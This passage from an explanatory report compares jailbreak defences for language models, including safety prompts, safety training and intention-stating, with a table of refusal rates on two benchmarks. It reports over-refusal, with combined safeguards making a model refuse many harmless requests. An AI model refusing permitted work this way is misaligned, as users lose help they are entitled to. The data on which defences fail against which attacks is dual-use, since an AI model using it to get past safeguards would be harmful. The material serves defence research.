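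Safety prompts work much better against some attacks than others, so a company can't tell from an average whether one will help against the attack it faces. A written warning nearly stopped the many-shot attack on Claude 2.0, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's priming prompt had a large effect on one attack and none on another.

The order of two prompt-based defences can also matter. Luo and Han combined the self-reminder with examples of refusal, which alone cut attack success by 12.1%. Putting the examples before the reminder cut it by 30.5%, slightly more than the 28% expected if the two worked independently. Putting the reminder first cut it by only 21.9%.

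### More caution or better judgement

A safeguard can reduce harmful answers by making the model refuse more of everything or by helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first *safety shift* and the second *harmfulness discrimination*. It compares 28 defences and combinations, mainly on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and text.

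Safety prompts and safety training mostly produced a general shift. Defences that reworked the query, for example by having the model first state the user's intention, tended to improve discrimination. The table gives results for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 on two benchmarks. MOSSBench is the harder test of over-refusal because its harmless requests look suspicious.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
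|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Safety prompt | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Safety training | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Safety prompt and training | 56% | 93% | 61% | 72% |
| Stating the intention | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Stating the intention and safety prompt | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |

On MM-SafetyBench, the safety prompt and safety training clearly reinforced each other. Together they led to refusals on 56% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% expected if their effects were independent and about 35% if their effects added in log-odds. The combination had little effect on harmless requests.

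The safeguards no longer reinforced each other on MOSSBench. The same combination refused 61% of harmful requests, below the 66% expected if the safeguards acted independently, and the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97% to 72%. Combining two safeguards that both raise caution can therefore make a model refuse many harmless requests, especially those that look harmful.

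Long and colleagues recommend combining a defence that raises caution with one that helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On MM-SafetyBench, stating the intention and adding the safety prompt produced three times as many refusals as the prompt alone, with no loss on harmless requests. On MOSSBench, however, this pair did only about as well as the best single defence, safety training. The researchers identified refusals by phrases such as "I am sorry", a method that can misclassify answers that apologise and then help.

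### A protective cue as another layer

Information about the user can also act as a safeguard, but none of these studies combined it with other safeguards. In Yildirim's experiment, the biography and disclosure mainly made Opus 4.5 refuse benign tasks more often, which looks more like general caution than better judgement. Combining such information with a safety prompt could make over-refusal worse.

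Where the cue enters the system probably also matters. A disclosure in the prompt and a safety prompt both work through the model's tendency to refuse, so a jailbreak that suppresses refusal could defeat both. A separate filter that receives an age estimate or a verified identity directly from the provider doesn't depend on that tendency, so its failures should overlap less with the model's, much as Yang's fixed rules overlapped less with the judges. An attacker could still look for requests that get past both the filter and the model.
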